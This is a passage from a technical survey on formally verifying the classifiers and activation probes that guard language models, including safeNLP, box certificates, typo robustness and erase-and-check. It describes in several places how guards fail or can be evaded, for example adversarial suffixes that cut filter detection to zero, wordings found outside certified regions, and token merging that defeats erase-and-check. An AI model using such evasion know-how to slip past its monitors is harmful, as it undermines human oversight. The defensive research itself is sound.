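Suppose a probe computes 1.96x₁ − 1.04x₂ + 0.5, and rounding its weights changes this to 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. The new score is higher by 0.04x₁ + 0.04x₂, which is between 0 and 0.08 when both activations lie between 0 and 1. Every input that the old probe scored above zero therefore stays flagged, and a verdict can change only where the old score was between −0.08 and 0. The proof has to handle both probes together, because bounding them separately gives ranges of −0.54 to 2.46 and −0.5 to 2.5, which would allow the scores to differ by as much as 3.04.

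A one-sided version is often more useful:

for every x in X, if f(x) > 0 then g(x) > 0

An operator who loosens a guard to reduce false alarms could use formal verification to show that the new version still flags everything the old one flagged in a particular region, such as the one around known virology attacks.

### Stating them in VNN-LIB 2.0

VNN-LIB is the standard format for giving such queries to a verifier. A query lists constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, and the verifier searches for an input that satisfies all of them. To prove a property, the user therefore has to describe a counterexample. For example, to prove that a guard flags everything in X, the user writes "x is in X and f(x) ≤ 0", where f(x) ≤ 0 means that the guard does not flag x. If the verifier returns UNSAT, no such input exists and the property holds. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language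 Challenge* (2025) criticises the original format for making users write this negation themselves and for allowing only one network per query.

Because of that second limit, researchers can't directly state any property that compares two inputs or two networks. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that they got around it by merging several networks into one large file. The proof then applied to the merged file, which nobody deployed, and the verifier couldn't reuse its bounds from one copy of a network on another.

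Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks. For a guard with two inputs, the query for monotonicity in x₁ now looks like this in ordinary notation:

g is the same network as f

x′₁ ≥ x₁ and x′₂ = x₂

g(x′) < f(x)

If the verifier returns UNSAT, the guard is monotone in x₁. The format has the keyword "equal-to" for the first line. Another keyword, "isomorphic-to", declares that two networks have the same structure but different weights, which fits a guard before and after retraining or quantisation. Both keywords let the verifier transfer bounds between the networks, and Roy and colleagues expect this to make verification much faster.

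Some of the other additions also suit guards. A network can have several inputs, so a query about an exchange classifier can constrain the prompt and the response separately. A query can refer to values inside a network, such as the vector that passes from the backbone to the head. A query must also state which type of number the network uses, and choosing "real" explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding.

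The logic and arithmetic are still sums, products and comparisons joined by "and" and "or", as in the first version. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes a compiler that turns "for all" statements into these queries. Neither tool helps decide which numbers represent a harmful request.

Verifier developers took up the new format quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version 2.0 specification, and that a side track had four benchmarks only in the new format. Two of those four use the ACAS Xu networks. α,β-CROWN refuted all 50 queries in the one named for monotonicity. In the one named for isomorphic networks, it proved 46 queries and refuted four. The organisers have not published descriptions of either benchmark, so it is unclear how realistic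 the queries are.

The refutations are unsurprising, since nobody designed ACAS Xu to be monotone. α,β-CROWN proved monotonicity for some of the database and video-streaming networks in the main track, where the application calls for it. A guard would probably also need to be designed or trained to be monotone before it passed.

### A guard that flags everything

A guard whose score is always 1 satisfies every specification that requires it to flag a harmful region. It is also perfectly robust, monotone, insensitive to changes and invariant to irrelevant features. It fails only specifications that require it to let a benign region through.

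A set of certificates therefore needs to include benign regions, which are harder to define than harmful ones. Casadio and colleagues drew regions only around the class that their classifiers should detect, because the other class was "all other sentences" and had no shared meaning. The benign traffic of a general chatbot is just as varied. A developer can still draw regions around difficult cases, such as benign security questions, which set off Google DeepMind's probe far more often than ordinary prompts did. Proofs for a few such regions would rule out a guard that flags everything, but showing a low false-alarm rate on real traffic would still take testing.

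### The embedding gap

Almost any small change to an image's pixels produces another image. By contrast, although a backbone turns every sentence into a vector, most vectors don't correspond to any sentence, and there is no general way to turn a vector back into text. This mismatch between a region of vectors and the sentences it should represent is called the embedding gap.

A ball around a sentence's vector may therefore contain no other sentence's vector. If so, a certificate of local robustness is true, but the original sentence is the only input it covers that a user could type.

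A region can also contain sentences that need different verdicts, in which case robustness is a fault. Suppose a monitor reads an agent's written reasoning and should flag "I will delete the logs" but not "I will not delete the logs". If the vectors for both sentences lie in the same ball, a robustness certificate for that ball proves that the monitor gets one of them wrong.

Casadio and colleagues give an example involving a classifier that should recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. They asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One rephrasing was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If that sentence's vector falls in a region where the classifier provably detects identity questions, the classifier is guaranteed to flag it wrongly.

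### Boxes built from typos and paraphrases

To narrow the gap, Casadio and colleagues build regions from sentences instead of choosing a radius. Their tool, ANTONIO, starts with a sentence that the guard should flag, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", and generates variants of it:

- Typos insert, delete, replace, swap or repeat a character.
- Word edits delete or repeat a word, change the word order or the form of a verb, or add a negation.
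- Paraphrases come from a language model.

The tool converts the original and its variants into vectors and draws the smallest box that contains them all. In each dimension j, the box runs from the lowest value to the highest:

aⱼ = min over the variants of E(s)ⱼ

bⱼ = max over the variants of E(s)ⱼ

Here E is the backbone and s is a variant. If three variants have the vectors (0.2, 0.7), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.9), the box runs from 0.2 to 0.3 in the first dimension and from 0.5 to 0.9 in the second. Its width in each dimension depends on how much the edits move the vector in that dimension, whereas a cube has the same width in every dimension.

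A box around harmful sentences can still include benign ones. Suppose two harmful sentences have the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a benign one has (0.8, 0.2). The smallest box around the harmful pair is the unit square, which contains the benign sentence. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the box shrinks to the line segment between the two harmful points and excludes the benign one. Casadio and colleagues similarly rotate their data to align the axes with the directions in which the vectors vary most. The tightest convex shape around the points would be more precise still, but the time needed to compute it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With seven points in 30 dimensions, it takes on the order of five trillion steps.

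Boxes that cover many sentences also go through a shrinking step, which moves one face of the box just past each known sentence of the wrong class. Versions of that sentence with typos may remain inside. If the guard classifies those versions correctly, no verifier can prove that the guard assigns the whole box to one class, so only a guard that misclassifies them could pass.

The method also relies on variants keeping the original meaning, which they don't always do. "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" is still a question about identity, so the negation is harmless. But changing "pain when straightening knee" to "no pain when straightening knee" might change whether it counts as a medical query, and Casadio and colleagues say they avoid negation on medical data for this reason. Paraphrasing can also change the meaning, as when "How long will I be contagious?" becomes "How many years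 will I be contagious?"

### Proved boxes and useful boxes

Casadio and colleagues tested the method on two small classifiers that were about 94% accurate on test sentences. One detects questions such as "Are you a robot?" and the other detects medical queries. The table shows the share of boxes that ERAN, an incomplete verifier, could prove, and the share of newly generated variants that fell inside at least one box.

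| Type of box | Robot questions: boxes proved | Robot questions: variants inside | Medical: boxes proved | Medical: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large box around the whole class | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Boxes from word edits | 1.80% | 47.67% | – | – |
| Boxes from paraphrases | – | – | 50.09% | 28.74% |

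The smallest cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no sentences. On the medical data, 989 of them together contained only 10 of the 11,209 new variants. Making a cube ten times as wide in 30 dimensions multiplies its volume by 10³⁰. The larger cube contains many more sentences, but the verifier fails on it.

Boxes built from variants contain more of the new variants than the cubes do, and a larger share of them can be proved. The word-edit boxes have about the same average volume as the cubes with ε = 0.05. Marabou, a complete verifier, proved 11.69% of the word-edit boxes and 1.79% of the cubes. The paraphrase boxes are about 200 times the volume of the cubes on average, yet Marabou proved 61.57% of them, compared with 37.96% of the cubes.

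Training the classifier on vectors inside the boxes that it was likely to get wrong helped further. The researchers searched for these vectors after each update. Marabou could then prove 45.12% of the word-edit boxes and 82.24% of the paraphrase boxes, while test accuracy fell by about one percentage point. α,β-CROWN proved 88.41% of the paraphrase boxes. Simply adding the paraphrases to the medical training data lowered the share Marabou could prove from 61.57% to 38.22%.

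These figures overstate the coverage. The 47.67% includes variants in word-edit boxes that no verifier could prove, and even after the special training, Marabou proved fewer than half of the boxes. If the proved boxes contain an average share of the variants, the proofs cover only about a fifth of all variants, and perhaps less, because small boxes are usually easier to prove.

The new variants also came from the same editing programs as the boxes, applied to the same sentences. The variants of the robot questions were all typos and word edits. The result is encouraging for accidental misspellings, but it gives no estimate for questions worded from scratch or for an attacker who searches for wordings outside the boxes.

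### The safeNLP benchmark

The same research group turned this work into safeNLP, the closest benchmark in the verification competition to a text guard. It uses two datasets. The first, R-U-A-Robot, has 6,800 sentences. Half of them are questions or possible questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. Recent EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines when asked. The second has 2,917 queries, including 1,417 medical ones collected from Reddit, and is meant for chatbots that should avoid giving medical advice.

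The backbone is Sentence-BERT, a transformer trained to give similar sentences nearby vectors. Each classifier receives the vector reduced to 30 numbers. It has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs, one for each class, with 4,226 parameters in total. The developers trained both using the search for difficult vectors described above.

Typos, word edits and Vicuna's paraphrases were used to draw a box around each sentence that a classifier should detect. In each of 1,080 randomly picked queries, the verifier has 20 seconds to prove that the classifier detects every vector in one box.

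In the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. SuperSimple, which doesn't branch, found all 662 counterexamples but proved only 161 of the 418 true properties, so many of them needed a search over the on/off settings. Networks this small can still expose faults in verifiers. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT received 86 penalties and nnenum received 54 for incorrect results or missing counterexamples.

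For heads of this size, the first premise holds easily. But α,β-CROWN refuted 61% of the specifications, even though the developers had trained the classifiers to satisfy them. And since every query requires detection, a classifier that always detected something would have yielded 1,080 proofs. The number of proofs is therefore a poor measure of a guard, although this doesn't matter for comparing verifiers.

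### From vectors back to sentences

The safeNLP developers suggest that verified models like these could filter the inputs to larger systems. A proof for a box S guarantees that the classifier detects every sentence whose vector lies in S, provided that the deployed backbone is the one used to build the boxes. The proof adds nothing for a sentence the operator already has, because checking whether the sentence is covered requires computing its vector, and the operator can then get the verdict by running the classifier on that vector.

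A proof about a set S of embeddings would be valuable for untested sentences if someone could also prove that a whole class of them, such as every misspelling of a known attack, has embeddings in S. The safeNLP proofs don't establish this, because each box is built from a sample of variants and a new misspelling may fall outside it. Proving that every variant falls inside the box would require verifying Sentence-BERT as well, or checking every variant in a finite list.

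The 662 counterexamples have the same limitation. Each is a vector that the classifier fails to detect, and there may be no sentence that produces it. The 61% refutation rate is therefore not an error rate on text. In Casadio and colleagues' experiments, similar classifiers with the same kind of training got 92–95% of test sentences right.

One way around the embedding gap is to choose a region that contains every vector the backbone can produce, so that nobody has to work out which vectors correspond to sentences. Suppose a probe reads 4,096 activations straight after the normalisation step in a transformer, before any learned rescaling. The squares of those activations always add up to at most 4,096. If rounding changes each of the probe's weights by at most 0.0001, its score can therefore change by at most 0.41 on any prompt.

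Monotonicity, bounded sensitivity and invariance also make sense over the backbone's whole range, so proving them there avoids the gap. Requiring one correct label over the whole range wouldn't make sense, because it includes both harmful and benign inputs. However, a guard that flags everything satisfies every property that avoids the gap this way. Ruling out such a guard requires specifying which inputs are benign, and for text that means defining a region by the meaning of the inputs in it.

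## Certificates for probes and classifier heads

Linear probes and the linear heads of text classifiers both compute a weighted sum z, which many of them convert into a score between 0 and 1:

z = w · x + b

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The second formula is the sigmoid function, and z is the logit. The guard flags an input when f(x) is above a threshold τ. Because the sigmoid increases with z, this happens exactly when z is above ln(τ / (1 − τ)), so a verifier can ignore the sigmoid and check the logit. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, and 0.8 to about 1.39.

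### The worst point in a box

The one-line check for a box, described earlier, sets each activation to the end of its range that lowers the score. If xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, this gives

lowest z = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

The point that produces this logit is in the box, so the answer is exact. If that point passes the threshold, every other point in the box does too. If it doesn't, it is a counterexample.

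Take a probe with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, a bias of −0.5 and a threshold of 0.5. The specification is that it flags every input with x₁ between 0.6 and 1, x₂ between −0.2 and 0.4, and x₃ between 0 and 1. The worst point is (0.6, 0.4, 0):

lowest z = 1.2 − 0.4 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.3

This is above zero, so the box is certified. If x₂ can go up to 0.8 instead, the lowest logit drops to −0.1 and the answer becomes SAT, with (0.6, 0.8, 0) as the counterexample. Raising the threshold can also break a certificate. At a threshold of 0.6, the logit has to exceed 0.41, and the original box fails.

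The box can also be rotated, like the boxes around sentence vectors in the previous section. Rotating the weights along with the box leaves every score unchanged, so the same formula gives an exact answer.

### The distance to the boundary

For a single vector, the distance to the nearest point where the verdict changes is

distance = |z − ln(τ / (1 − τ))| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The centre of the original box, (0.8, 0.1, 0.5), has a logit of 1.25. Since ‖w‖ is about 2.29, the boundary is 0.55 away, and no shorter change can alter the verdict.

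If every activation may instead move by up to ε, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 3.5 here, so the largest safe ε is 0.36. With 4,096 activations, the sum of the absolute weights can be up to 64 times the length of the weight vector. A probe may therefore tolerate a fairly long move in one direction but only a tiny change in all its activations at once.

### Regions around 10,000 harmful examples

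In May 2026, Kezins and colleagues applied the box formula to the heads of three classifiers that they had trained to detect toxic text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They took 10,000 harmful examples from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated statements about minority groups. They ran each example through the backbone, recorded the vector that reaches the head, and built regions around these vectors in three ways:

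- One rotated box contains all 10,000 vectors.
- Several smaller boxes each contain one cluster of similar vectors.
- A Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, describes where the vectors tend to lie.

For the boxes, the specification is that the head flags every vector inside. The mixture gives a probabilistic certificate, the share of the fitted distribution that the head flags. This also has a closed form, because a weighted sum of normally distributed activations is itself normally distributed. If component c has weight πc, centre μc and covariance matrix Σc, then

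coverage = Σ πc Φ( (w · μc + b − ln(τ / (1 − τ))) / √(wᵀΣc w) )

where the sum runs over the components and Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s. For the three-weight probe, take a single component centred on (0.8, 0.1, 0.5), with independent standard deviations of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The logit then has a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.56, so the coverage is 98.7%.

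Kezins and colleagues chose two thresholds for each classifier, using 100 harmful and 100 benign test examples. The "optimal" threshold gives the best balance between catching harmful examples and passing benign ones. The "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score among the 100 harmful examples. The counts of flagged examples below follow from their published precision and recall.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
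|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Harmful test examples flagged | 86 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Benign test examples flagged | 6 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Single box | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Several boxes | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Mixture coverage | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Benign test examples flagged | 59 of 100 | 83 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
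| Single box and several boxes | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Mixture coverage | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful examples | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Every box configuration failed at both thresholds, including those for the Llama classifier, which had caught all 100 harmful test examples. Kezins and colleagues conclude that none of the classifiers offers a strict guarantee over the harmful region, and that red-teaming can't substitute for verification.

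### Why the boxes failed

The single-box results follow from the last row of the table. The verifier must return SAT for a box that contains all 10,000 examples if the classifier misses even one of them, and each classifier missed at least one. Running the classifiers on the examples would have been enough to show this.

Kezins and colleagues argue that these misses show the SAT results are more than an artefact of drawing the boxes too large, since real harmful text already gets through. That is a fair reply to anyone who doubts that the classifiers fail, but it also means that the failures they can point to came from testing.

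Verifying a linear head over a region drawn around a set of examples can't improve on testing the examples themselves. The head's lowest logit over the smallest convex region containing the examples always occurs at one of them, so scoring the examples verifies that whole region. A box around the examples adds only space that contains none of them.

That space is enormous in high dimensions. The worst corner of the box combines the least favourable value that any example reached in each direction. Among 10,000 draws from a normal distribution, the lowest is typically about 3.85 standard deviations below the mean. If d uncorrelated directions contribute equally to the logit, the corner's logit is 3.85√d standard deviations below the average logit. This is about 246 standard deviations for Llama's 4,096 dimensions and about 107 for GPT-2's 768. Real contributions are unequal, which reduces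 these figures, but the single boxes would very probably have failed even if the classifiers had caught every example.

Another problem is that the GPT-2 box contains many benign vectors. Kezins and colleagues define precision as the share of benign vectors that the box excludes. In a trial with 9,900 of the examples, the box's precision was 56%, so 44 of the 100 benign vectors were inside it. The classifier flags only 25 benign examples at the optimal threshold, so it correctly passes at least 19 of those 44, and each of these correct verdicts violates the specification.

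Probes, too, can have trouble separating harmful and benign requests on the same topic. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested linear probes on five language models with 70 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests, each pair matched by topic. With thresholds set on broader data, the probes caught 94–100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69–99% of the legitimate ones. A certified region around harmful activations could therefore include activations from legitimate requests, and the certificate would guarantee that the probe flags those too.

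Some of the examples may also have the wrong label. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) generated the statements by giving GPT-3 either toxic or benign prompts. In a check of 62 toxic prompts, human annotators agreed that the resulting statement was toxic 67.7% of the time. For a smaller part of the dataset, generated to fool a classifier, they agreed 40.3% of the time. Kezins and colleagues kept the prompts with the responses, which makes mislabeling less of a problem. In one of the missed examples they print, the prompt is a list of insults about women and the response is a harmless remark about news articles.

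The clustered boxes are a better test, because clustering can leave outliers outside every box. But each published SAT result covers a whole configuration, so it shows only that at least one box failed. The share of boxes that passed would be more useful.

Even a box that passed might cover few new examples. In the trial, Llama's single box contained only 23% of the held-out harmful vectors, compared with 83% for GPT-2. Kezins and colleagues say this is because Llama's harmful vectors are widely dispersed, and also mention the number of dimensions. The number of dimensions could account for much of the gap. A new example has about a 2 in 9,901 chance of setting a new high or low in any one direction. If the directions were independent, it would stay inside the box 86% of the time with GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 44% of the time with Llama's 4,096.

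### What the mixture figures measure

The mixture avoids the empty corners, but its coverage figures are lower than the detection rates in direct tests. BERT's mixture coverage is 55%, although the classifier caught 86 of the 100 harmful test examples at the same threshold. Llama's mixture coverage is 80%, although its classifier caught all 100. Either the test examples are unrepresentative of the 10,000, or the fitted distributions are inaccurate.

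BERT's mixture has only one component, so its predicted logit has the same mean and standard deviation as the classifier's logits on the 10,000 examples. Fitting a bell curve to those logits would therefore give the same 55%. Counting the examples that pass the threshold would be simpler and assume less. Llama's mixture also ignores correlations between activations. A full covariance matrix for 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million separate entries, too many to estimate from 10,000 examples. Kezins and colleagues list this as a limitation.

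Coverage was higher at the pessimistic thresholds, but the classifiers flagged many benign examples. BERT reached 100% coverage while flagging 59 of the 100 benign examples, and GPT-2 flagged 83. These thresholds are also based on very little data. A classifier that catches all of 100 harmful examples could still have a true miss rate of up to about 3%, and the lowest score among the 10,000 examples was far below the pessimistic threshold for all three classifiers.

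Even a perfectly fitted mixture would describe only text like the ToxiGen examples. Users write about other things, and attackers look for text that is unlikely under the mixture. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee for kinds of harm missing from the examples, such as help with weapons, and that it doesn't verify the backbone.

### Multilayer and attention probes

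The closed form works because the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, and it remains one when averaged over tokens. The simplest probe in Kramár and colleagues' comparison takes the mean of the token scores w · xⱼ over a whole prompt. If each token's activations vary within their own box, the lowest possible mean is the mean of the tokens' lowest scores.

A maximum can be just as easy to verify. Suppose a linear probe flags a prompt when a moving average of its token scores passes the threshold at any position. Lowering one token's score never raises a moving average, so the worst case is when every token has its lowest possible score, and the verifier only has to check that case.

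The MultiMax probe from the same study has several heads, each of which picks its highest-scoring token:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the vector for token j after a small ReLU network, and vₕ is a learned vector for head h. The activations that are worst for one head may not be worst for another, so adding the heads' separate minima gives a sound bound that may be too low. Without the ReLU network, a linear program would give the exact minimum. Proving that the probe passes a benign region is harder, because the verifier must find the maximum and consider every choice of token for each head.

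The closed form doesn't work with the ReLU network in either case. For example, the earlier toy guard with three ReLUs has a score of 0.5 plus the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. Every corner of its box scores 1.5, but the lowest score, 0.5, is in the middle. Checking only the corners would miss that minimum, so the verifier needs bound propagation and perhaps branch and bound.

Attention probes compute an average whose weights depend on the activations:

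f = Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)

The division is less of an obstacle than it looks. The denominator is always positive, so f is above a limit t exactly when

Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ − t) > 0

If the tokens vary independently, the verifier can minimise each token's term separately, and each term depends on only two numbers, q · yⱼ and v · yⱼ. This is the easy case in Ataei's analysis of attention, because the query q is fixed once training ends.

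Suppose a prompt has two tokens, with v · y equal to 2 for the first and −1 for the second, and q · y equal to 0 for both. Their average value is 0.5, so a probe with a threshold of 0 flags the prompt. If q · y can rise to 1 for the second token, the weighted sum before normalization can fall to 2 − e, or about −0.72, and the probe can miss the prompt even though neither value has changed. The certificate holds only if the rise stays below ln 2, about 0.69.

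When a probe has several heads, as Google DeepMind's probe for Gemini does, its score no longer splits into one term per token, so an exact certificate would need a search.

### Which activations real text can reach

A counterexample matters to an operator if some harmful prompt produces that vector or one close to it. Kezins and colleagues say that turning a counterexample back into text is "fundamentally impossible" because a single vector compresses the whole prompt.

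Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. Their result covers transformers that read from left to right, such as GPT-2 and Llama, but not BERT. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with measure zero. Since some choice of weights separates the two prompts, random initial weights separate them with probability 1, and training preserves this. In billions of comparisons on six models, the researchers found no two prompts with the same vector.

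Nikolaou and colleagues can also recover the text if they have the vector for every token. Their algorithm tries each token in the vocabulary until one produces the first vector, then does the same for the second, and so on. A counterexample provides only the last vector. Recovering the text from that alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method for future work.

Most counterexamples probably don't correspond to any text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, point out that the possible prompts form a countable set, so the vectors they produce are isolated points. They studied steering, in which a developer adds a chosen vector to a model's activations, and proved that almost surely no prompt produces the steered activations exactly. Their theorem doesn't cover the corner of a box, but it would also be a remarkable coincidence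 if a prompt produced that exact point.

A near match is enough for an attacker, however. In the three-weight example, the counterexample's logit is −0.1, so the probe also misses any harmful prompt whose activation vector is within 0.04 of it. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close the activations of natural prompts can come to steered ones. The number of prompts alone doesn't rule out a near match, since Llama has more possible 250-token prompts than a 4,096-dimensional box has corners.

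As described in the previous section, a freshly normalised vector of 4,096 activations has a length of at most 64. A verifier can add this limit to the box to exclude some unreachable vectors near its corners, and a computer can still solve the resulting problem efficiently.

### How far ordinary typos move activations

Typos give a more practical idea of how large a certified region needs to be. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, measured their effect on Llama-3.1-8B. They found that a typo hardly changes the length R of an activation vector but rotates it by some angle θ. The vector therefore moves a distance of about

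2R sin(θ/2)

A certificate based on the distance to the boundary covers the typo if the boundary is further away than that.

The table shows the rotation at the end of the user's message, the position that many probes read. The last column follows from the formula.

| Change to the prompt | Tokens before the reading | Rotation | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° | 0.06R |
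| Neighbouring key | 10 | 4.7° | 0.08R |
| Question mark replaced by full stop | 1 | 7.9° | 0.14R |
| Question mark replaced by slash | 1 | 26.4° | 0.46R |
| A different prompt altogether | – | 34.6° | 0.59R |

The rotation averaged 43–56° at the typo and fell to less than 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens, so typos near the end of a message matter most. In one example, adding two misspellings to a request for a phishing email and removing its final full stop rotated the vector by 31.6°, although Llama gave exactly the same refusal. A ball wide enough to cover that edit would reach almost as far as a typical unrelated prompt. It would probably include benign requests, so a probe that classified them correctly could not pass verification.

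A ball also includes changes in the worst direction, which typos rarely cause. David and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts and applied up to five small edits to each test prompt, 3.3 characters on average. The median malicious prompt's score hardly changed, but one in 20 fell by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the false alarm rate held at 1%, the detection rate dropped from 97.4% to 85.4%. When an edit changes the verdict, no valid certificate can cover both versions of the prompt.

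The loss depended heavily on which tokens the probe read:

| Probe | Closed form for a box | Points lost to a few edits near the end | Points lost to typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | Yes | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | Yes | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| ReLU network, average of all tokens | No | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention, all tokens | No | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax, all tokens | No | 0.5 | 3.9 |

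A ReLU network that read only the last token lost 12.5 points, so the extra layer didn't help by itself. Averaging a linear probe over 16 tokens removed most of the loss from edits near the end, and the probe is still easy to verify.

David and colleagues found an even better remedy for a probe that reads one token. They added about 30 tokens of fixed text after the user's message, took the reading at the end of that text, and then discarded the text so that it couldn't affect the model's reply. The loss fell to 0.6 points, compared with 3.7 when they trained the original probe on prompts with typos. The probe is still linear, so the closed form still applies, and because typos shift its activations less, a smaller region can cover the same typos.

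Like typos, numerical differences between runs of the same model can shift activations, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measures how this affects probes. Unfamiliar text is a larger problem for the linear probe. Its accuracy was above 99% on prompts from its training datasets, but averaged 77.5% when David and colleagues held out one dataset at a time and tested the probe on it. A region drawn around known attacks may not contain the held-out prompts, even if it leaves generous room for typos.

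## Guarantees stated over text instead of vectors

The proofs so far all use the guard's weights, and most cover regions of vectors that may contain hardly any sentences. Another family of methods treats the guard as a black box. These methods run the guard on many edited versions of a prompt and combine the verdicts in a way that yields a guarantee, regardless of the guard's internals. They work on guards of any size, including those the operator can only reach through another company's interface. Each region is a set of token sequences, which removes the embedding gap.

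### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced the simplest of these methods, erase-and-check. They designed it for attacks that append a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request. The operator picks d, the maximum number of tokens to erase. The procedure runs a guard, called the filter, on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has erased d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure flags the prompt.

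The guarantee takes three lines to prove:

1. Let P be a harmful prompt that the filter flags, and let α be any suffix of at most d tokens.
2. When P + α arrives, one of the versions has exactly the tokens of α erased, and that version is P.
3. The filter flags P, so the procedure flags P + α.

With d = 20 and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 21 filter calls cover about 10⁹⁴ possible suffixes. The proof assumes only that the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, and a version for randomised filters replaces verdicts with probabilities. However, the guarantee is stated in tokens, and attackers type characters. If an appended "ing" merges with "bomb" into a single token, erasing whole tokens no longer recovers the original prompt.

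Erase-and-check is certain to catch at least the share of harmful prompts that its filter catches when nobody is attacking it. With Llama 2 prompted to act as the filter, that share was 92% of 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. At d = 20, the procedure let through 97% of 520 harmless prompts. A filter fine-tuned from DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, caught all 120 harmful test prompts, and the procedure using it let through 98% of the harmless ones.

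The theorem matters here because a 12-token suffix optimised against the bare DistilBERT filter cut its detection rate to zero. But the 92% and 100% are still test results, and the test was fairly easy because the harmless prompts came from ChatGPT and DistilBERT had trained on other prompts from the same two sources.

### Counting the filter calls

An attacker can also insert tokens in the middle of a request, as one block or scattered. The same proof works if the procedure erases every possible block, or every possible set of tokens, but the number of versions grows quickly. For a prompt that arrives with 100 tokens:

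| Added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| A suffix of up to 20 | 21 |
| One block of up to 20, anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3, scattered | 166,751 |
| Up to 6, scattered | about 1.27 billion |

Kumar and colleagues took 28 seconds per prompt to check for up to six scattered adversarial tokens, using DistilBERT on one data-centre GPU. Their prompts were short, and erasing up to six tokens from a 20-token prompt gives only 60,460 versions, including the original. They knew of no attack that scattered its tokens.

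Some probes satisfy the suffix guarantee automatically. Most large language models process text from left to right, so a token's activations don't depend on anything after it. If a probe scores every token and flags the prompt when any score passes the threshold, a flagged prompt therefore stays flagged after a suffix of any length. Google DeepMind's probe for Gemini uses the highest ten-token average anywhere in the prompt, so it should have this property too, but a probe that averages over the whole prompt doesn't.

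### False alarms

Every extra version is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of texts and its errors were independent, checking 21 versions would raise the false-alarm rate to 2.1%, and checking 1,811 would raise it to 84%. Versions of the same prompt are similar, so the real increase is smaller. Llama 2's accuracy on harmless prompts fell faster when Kumar and colleagues erased blocks than when they erased suffixes. DistilBERT's stayed above 98%, probably because they had trained it on harmless prompts with tokens missing. Even so, a 2–3% false-alarm rate is 40 to 60 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, although the two sets of prompts are very different.

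Better training can't remove all of these errors, because the guarantee itself requires some of them. If the filter flags "How do I build a bomb", the procedure must also flag "How do I build a bomb shelter?", which only adds a little text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in which the suffix "answer by refusing and explaining why this is dangerous" can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. A 20-token suffix is long enough to change a request's meaning in this way.

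### Randomised smoothing

Erase-and-check covers only added tokens, while randomised smoothing can also cover replaced ones. It makes many noisy copies of the prompt, runs the guard on each, and flags the prompt if the share of flagged copies is above a threshold. The simplest version masks each token (replaces it with a blank) independently with probability β.

To see why the vote is stable, take two prompts x and x′ that differ in d tokens, and mask the same positions in both. With probability βᵈ, the mask hides all d differences. The two copies are then identical and the guard must give them the same verdict. In the worst case, every other copy of x′ goes unflagged. Writing g(x) for the probability that the guard flags a random copy of x, this gives

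g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − βᵈ)

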